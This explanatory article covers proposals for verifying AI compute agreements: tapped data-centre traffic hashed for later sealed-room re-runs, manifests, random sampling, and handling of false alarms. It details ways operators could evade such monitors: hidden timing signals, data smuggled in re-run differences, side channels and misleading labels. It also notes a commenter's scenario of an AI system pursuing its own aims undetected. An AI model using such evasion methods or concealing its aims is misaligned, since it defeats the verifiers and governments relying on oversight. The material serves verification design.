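In an example from the Oxford paper, a user asks a chatbot a question and gets an answer of 120 tokens. The answer leaves the data centre as a stream of small packets, one for each token. The tap groups packets in the order they pass, 150 at a time in this example, and computes one hash for each group. It cannot detect where an answer ends, so the first hash covers the whole answer and the first 30 tokens of somebody else's.

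The tap sends the hash to the verifier through an optical fibre. A splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light between two fibres, gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator has the same traffic, so it can compute the hash itself and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. Both sides record when the hash arrives. The tap does not add its own timestamp, because the timestamp's last digits could carry a hidden message.

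The operator stores the traffic on site and writes a manifest, a list that matches the hashes to particular answers, file transfers and other activities.

Weeks later, the verifier draws this hash at random and sends it through a one-way link to a sealed room in the data centre. The operator must supply the 150 packets, the manifest entries, both users' questions and whatever else is needed to repeat the calculation, such as the model's weights and the number of requests the chips processed together. The room contains at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each system checks that the packets match the recorded hash, re-runs the job and tests whether the rules allowed it, for instance whether the model is on an approved list.

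If the systems agree, a short verdict leaves the room on a link that both sides can watch. For a clean record, the verdict can be just the hash. Otherwise, Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure:

| What happens | What follows |
|---|---|
| The operator can't produce traffic that matches the hash | The operator has failed the check |
| The traffic matches the hash, but the re-run gives a different answer | Investigation, because the record may be false or the equipment may be faulty |
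| The computer systems disagree with each other | No verdict leaves the room, and an investigation begins |

The re-runs need powerful AI chips, which the verifier may not trust. Cankaya therefore proposes that a simple, trusted computer give the chips the inputs but withhold the operator's declared answer, so that a tampered chip can't fake a match.

### Fixed, but unreadable

The hash commits the operator because changing a single character of the traffic gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct other traffic with the same hash. It keeps the traffic private because nobody can calculate the traffic from the hash.

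If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could still work out the token by hashing all 200,000 or so possibilities and finding the one that matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could try about 5 × 10^20 possibilities in a month. That is enough to guess a sequence of almost seven tokens, if about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each one. They recommend sending users at least ten tokens at a time, or computing each hash over about 100 packets, which makes guessing infeasible.

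A bigger worry for the operator is that the verifier's tap and computers in the sealed room handle the traffic in readable form. Rival governments would not trust each other's chips, and researchers have shown that sabotage during manufacture can leave almost no visible trace. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

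Both designs therefore let each side use its own chips and watch what the other side's chips send. The splitters contain no electronics, so experts from both sides can examine them under a microscope. The operator also passes the verifier's signals through its own equipment, which removes any message hidden in their timing. The verifier gets a copy of the result to check that the operator has not changed the content.

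The sealed room needs the strictest protection, because even a few leaked bits could matter there. But it may need only three racks of computers, so guarding it is much easier than guarding the whole data centre to the same standard. A dishonest device could still leak one yes-or-no fact to the verifier each time it failed on purpose, and this is hard to prevent completely. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree on how many failures are acceptable.

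Cryptography might eventually replace the room. In a zero-knowledge proof, the operator shows mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result, without revealing the private data behind it. The method is slow. Cankaya cites a test in which one chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a fairly small language model over 2,048 tokens. Even at that speed, the proofs could be used to check a random sample of requests. If 100 of a site's 200,000 chips only produced these proofs, they could complete about 11,000 a day, and a day without failures would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.03% of the requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya estimates that the same result would take 1,000 chips. However, the proofs work with whole numbers, and no one has yet solved how to reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips inside them.

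### What the manifest adds

Without a manifest, the verifier would not know whether a hash came from a chatbot's answer, a software update or a maintenance session. It would have to request long stretches of traffic and hope that they contained complete files. The manifest lets it pick whole items and check some kinds more often than others. Cankaya suggests a public manifest with broad labels and a private, detailed one that only the systems in the sealed room would receive.

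The labels are the operator's claims, like the figures in a fuel plant's mailbox, and checks in the room compare them with the traffic. If the operator labels a copy of an undeclared model as a chatbot's answer, a check will show that the label is false. The verifier should still draw part of its sample without regard to labels, because an operator that knew which labels were rarely checked would use them for anything it wanted to hide. The operator should also have to commit to the manifest before each draw. Otherwise it could see which hashes the verifier had picked and then choose the most innocent label that fits the traffic.

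### Compared with a sealed mailbox

The traffic record differs from a mailbox at a fuel plant in who makes it, how long the evidence lasts and what the inspector can examine:

| | Fuel plant | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the record | The operator's staff | The tap, plus the operator's manifest |
| What the inspectorate holds in advance | Declared figures | Hashes it cannot read |
| Time available for checking | Usually days | A year or more |
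| What the inspector examines | The uranium | Stored evidence of a finished calculation |

At Westinghouse, most declarations came a day after the event. A tap sends its hash as the traffic passes, so the operator cannot delay or omit the entry. If the tap stopped sending hashes, the verifier would notice. The tap is closer to the scales and cameras at Portsmouth than to the mailbox there, but the scales only weighed the cylinders, while the hash commits the operator to every character that crossed the cable.

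Storing records for a long time avoids the problem in the Westinghouse trial, where assemblies left before anyone could check them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fit on 45,000 hard disks costing €22.5 million. Compression and less wasteful packaging could shrink that by a factor of 100 or more. Retesting old records with better methods might expose some cheating late, but a penalty years later may not deter anyone. A year's worth of users' conversations is also a tempting target for thieves, and privacy law may force the operator to delete some of it sooner.

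Unlike on-site inspections, these checks require no travel, so the verifier can make them every day. The operator may know exactly when they will happen, as long as it doesn't know which records the verifier will choose.

The disadvantage is that inspectors can check the computation only after it has finished. An inspector with a neutron collar can measure the declared uranium itself, but a chip that has moved on to another job holds no trace of the old one, or of any secret job in between. Cankaya and colleagues argue that if enough samples match, the operator would have had no time or computing power left for secret work. That is true only if the verifier also knows how much computation the chips could have done, and power metering has not solved that accounting problem.

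### What it might cost, and what exists

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept such a system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These are targets. The estimates for individual parts are mostly lower:

| Part | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Taps on outside cables | About 0.01% of the data centre's cost |
| Taps on the internal storage network | 0.3% to 0.5% |
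| Taps on the network between chips | 0.2% to 1.5% |
| Disks for one year of outside traffic | Under 1% |
| Protection against hidden signals | Under 1% of the cluster's cost |

The figure for outside cables comes from *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. It is $885,000 for about 150 programmable chips and 300 optical transceivers, which allows for 100 times the expected traffic at a data centre that cost about $9.3 billion. The last row comes from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a report on the same institute's website.

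If every part were at the top of its range, the total would be about 4%, which meets the 10% target but not the 1% one. A system with taps only on the outside cables might total less than 2%. Both totals exclude the computers in the sealed room, the guards, the installation, the staff who would investigate failures, and lost business. All of a unit's outside traffic must pass through its tap, so a broken tap could cost the operator of 256 chips about $100,000 a day.

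Neither design exists as a complete system. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 1/8,000 of the traffic they estimate for a site with 100,000 chips. Specialised hardware already does similar work much faster, which makes this gap less serious. The German stock exchange, for example, uses 60 commercial tap devices to record trading traffic. But the exchange trusts its own equipment, whereas taps in an inspected data centre would have to work between two governments that trust neither each other nor each other's chips. The Oxford paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

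Limiting data exchange between groups of chips, an approach Scher and Thiergart describe, is simpler and further along. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits distinguished training from inference, and describes a prototype from the engineering company Amodo. But these limits would reveal much less about what a model is used for.

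### Does a small sample deter?

Nobody could check every record, and Cankaya argues that nobody needs to. The argument uses a model by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell of a party that will cheat only if it can stay hidden. Cheating does not pay for such a party when

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

Suppose an operator falsifies 0.1% of its records and the verifier checks 300 a day. The chance of finding at least one false record on any one day is 26%, so the penalty would have to be about four times what the operator hoped to gain to deter cheating. Over ten days the chance rises to 95%, and over a month it is nearly 100%. Large-scale secret AI development takes months, so the operator would have to escape detection every day throughout that time.

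This reverses the usual problem in computer security, where an attacker needs to succeed only once. A government that wants to stay in the agreement has to avoid being exposed even once. Cankaya concedes that the government could practise on a copy of the system and use only the methods that worked there, but it would still have to get past every layer of protection each time.

One critic commented on the version of Cankaya's paper posted to LessWrong, an online forum, that exact re-runs are much more demanding than the paper implies, because a single component with variable results can stop the results from matching. The critic also argued that companies would move serious work elsewhere if monitored computers became slow and awkward to use. Cankaya replied that inference software normally gives identical results under fixed conditions, and pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose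 V4 model runs on fully repeatable code. The critic accepted this for inference but not for training. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready.

Another commenter noted that the deterrence model assumes a human adversary. If an AI system were pursuing its own aims through permitted work, its records would be accurate and every re-run would match. The threat of exposure might not deter it either.

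The most damaging objection seems to be about false alarms. Some rules, such as a ban on using AI for fraud, require judgement, and Cankaya would have AI programs screen the records for violations. A reader named Fowler expected these programs to flag so many innocent records that a cheating operator could persuade the verifier to disregard the flags. The critic of exact re-runs agreed, and added that a cheater whose violations looked like ordinary errors would not need to avoid the sample. The chance of detection in the formula would then be the chance of both drawing a false record and convincing people that it is false.

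### When an honest record fails

As with re-runs from the operator's own log, an honest operator's records can fail to match because of memory errors, incomplete details about the software or bugs in the checking program. If 0.1% of them fail, 300 checks have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. That many error-free checks would have the same chance of catching an operator that falsifies 0.1% of its records, so the verifier can't tell from one failed check which of these operators it is dealing with.

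With 300 checks every day, an honest operator would have a false alarm on about 95 days a year. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier called each one a violation, but an operator could cheat freely if the verifier ignored them all.

Counting failures over a longer period makes it easier to tell a cheating operator from an honest one. The honest operator would average 9 failures in 30 days, while one that also falsified 0.1% of its records would average 18. If the verifier opened an investigation at 16 failures, it would investigate the honest operator in about 2% of such periods and the cheating one in about 71%. Over 90 days, with a threshold of 40 failures, the figures would be about 1% and 98%.

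However, this works only if the verifier knows the honest failure rate. If an operator was already cheating when the parties measured that rate, the measured rate would include its violations, much as hidden training spoiled the reference recordings in Kimpson's test. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system before they use it and find out what typically causes false alarms. Some of that testing should be done on computers the operator does not control.

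The verifier can also investigate the failed record, because it is still in storage. If the checking equipment caused the failure, a second re-run will probably match. If the error occurred during the original calculation, the stored answer is wrong, and every re-run will disagree with it, as it would with a false record. The verifier then has to look for other signs, such as an error in the hardware logs or a cluster of failures on the same servers. It is easier to judge a case where the operator can't produce data that matches the hash, because rounding differences can't explain that. A broken disk could explain it, so the operator should keep a backup.

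The two sides need to agree on these steps before the first alarm, because afterwards the accused government will want to call every failure a fault and its rival may want to call it cheating. The operator also needs to know how much more of its data investigators can demand, or a verifier could use false alarms to obtain secrets. Cankaya calls for a procedure in which the operator discloses more at each stage until the parties can attribute the failure to a technical error or to malice, but leaves the details open as a partly political question. *If you can't trust then verify*, a blog post from the Canary Institute, suggests using a neutral third party's computer in the sealed room to assess how serious the case is, or having a team of people visit.

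Even a good procedure will leave some discrepancies unexplained. At Portsmouth, the operator's logs explained the discrepancies for all but one cylinder, and the IAEA could still reach a conclusion because the rest of the evidence agreed. An AI agreement would need a rule for unexplained discrepancies, such as a limit on how many a site may have in a year before the verifier gets wider access.

### What the taps can miss

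Results could leave the building by a route other than the tapped cables, such as radio signals or power lines. *Suppressing Side Channels* proposes combining enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced hardware inspections. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such leaks below about a thousand bits a second, but not to stop them altogether. That limit would rule out smuggling a large model, but a secret job with a very small, valuable result could still succeed.

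An operator could also hide information inside legitimate answers. If the verifier accepts small differences in a re-run, the operator can use those differences to carry data. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a site with 200,000 chips could send out a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. Requiring re-runs to match exactly would remove most of this capacity. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, another 2026 design, proposes measuring it instead. The operator would have to show how well a permitted calculation predicts a randomly chosen output. The better the prediction, the less hidden data the output could contain.

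Training is harder to monitor than inference, because most of its data moves between chips and never reaches the outside cables. The verifier would need taps inside the data centre, and could record only random samples there because the volume of traffic is so great. Training across several sites would add heavily used links between them, which are hard to secure.

The verifier could look for secret work that sends nothing out by occasionally having the operator fill the chips' memory with random data, then asking for pieces of it at short notice. If the operator returned the right pieces fast enough, the memory would have no room for an undeclared model. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. Amodo has begun experiments with this method.

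None of this works at a data centre the verifier doesn't know about. A commenter objected that the plan therefore depends on reliable chip tracking. Cankaya agreed and replied that the solutions are more political than technical.
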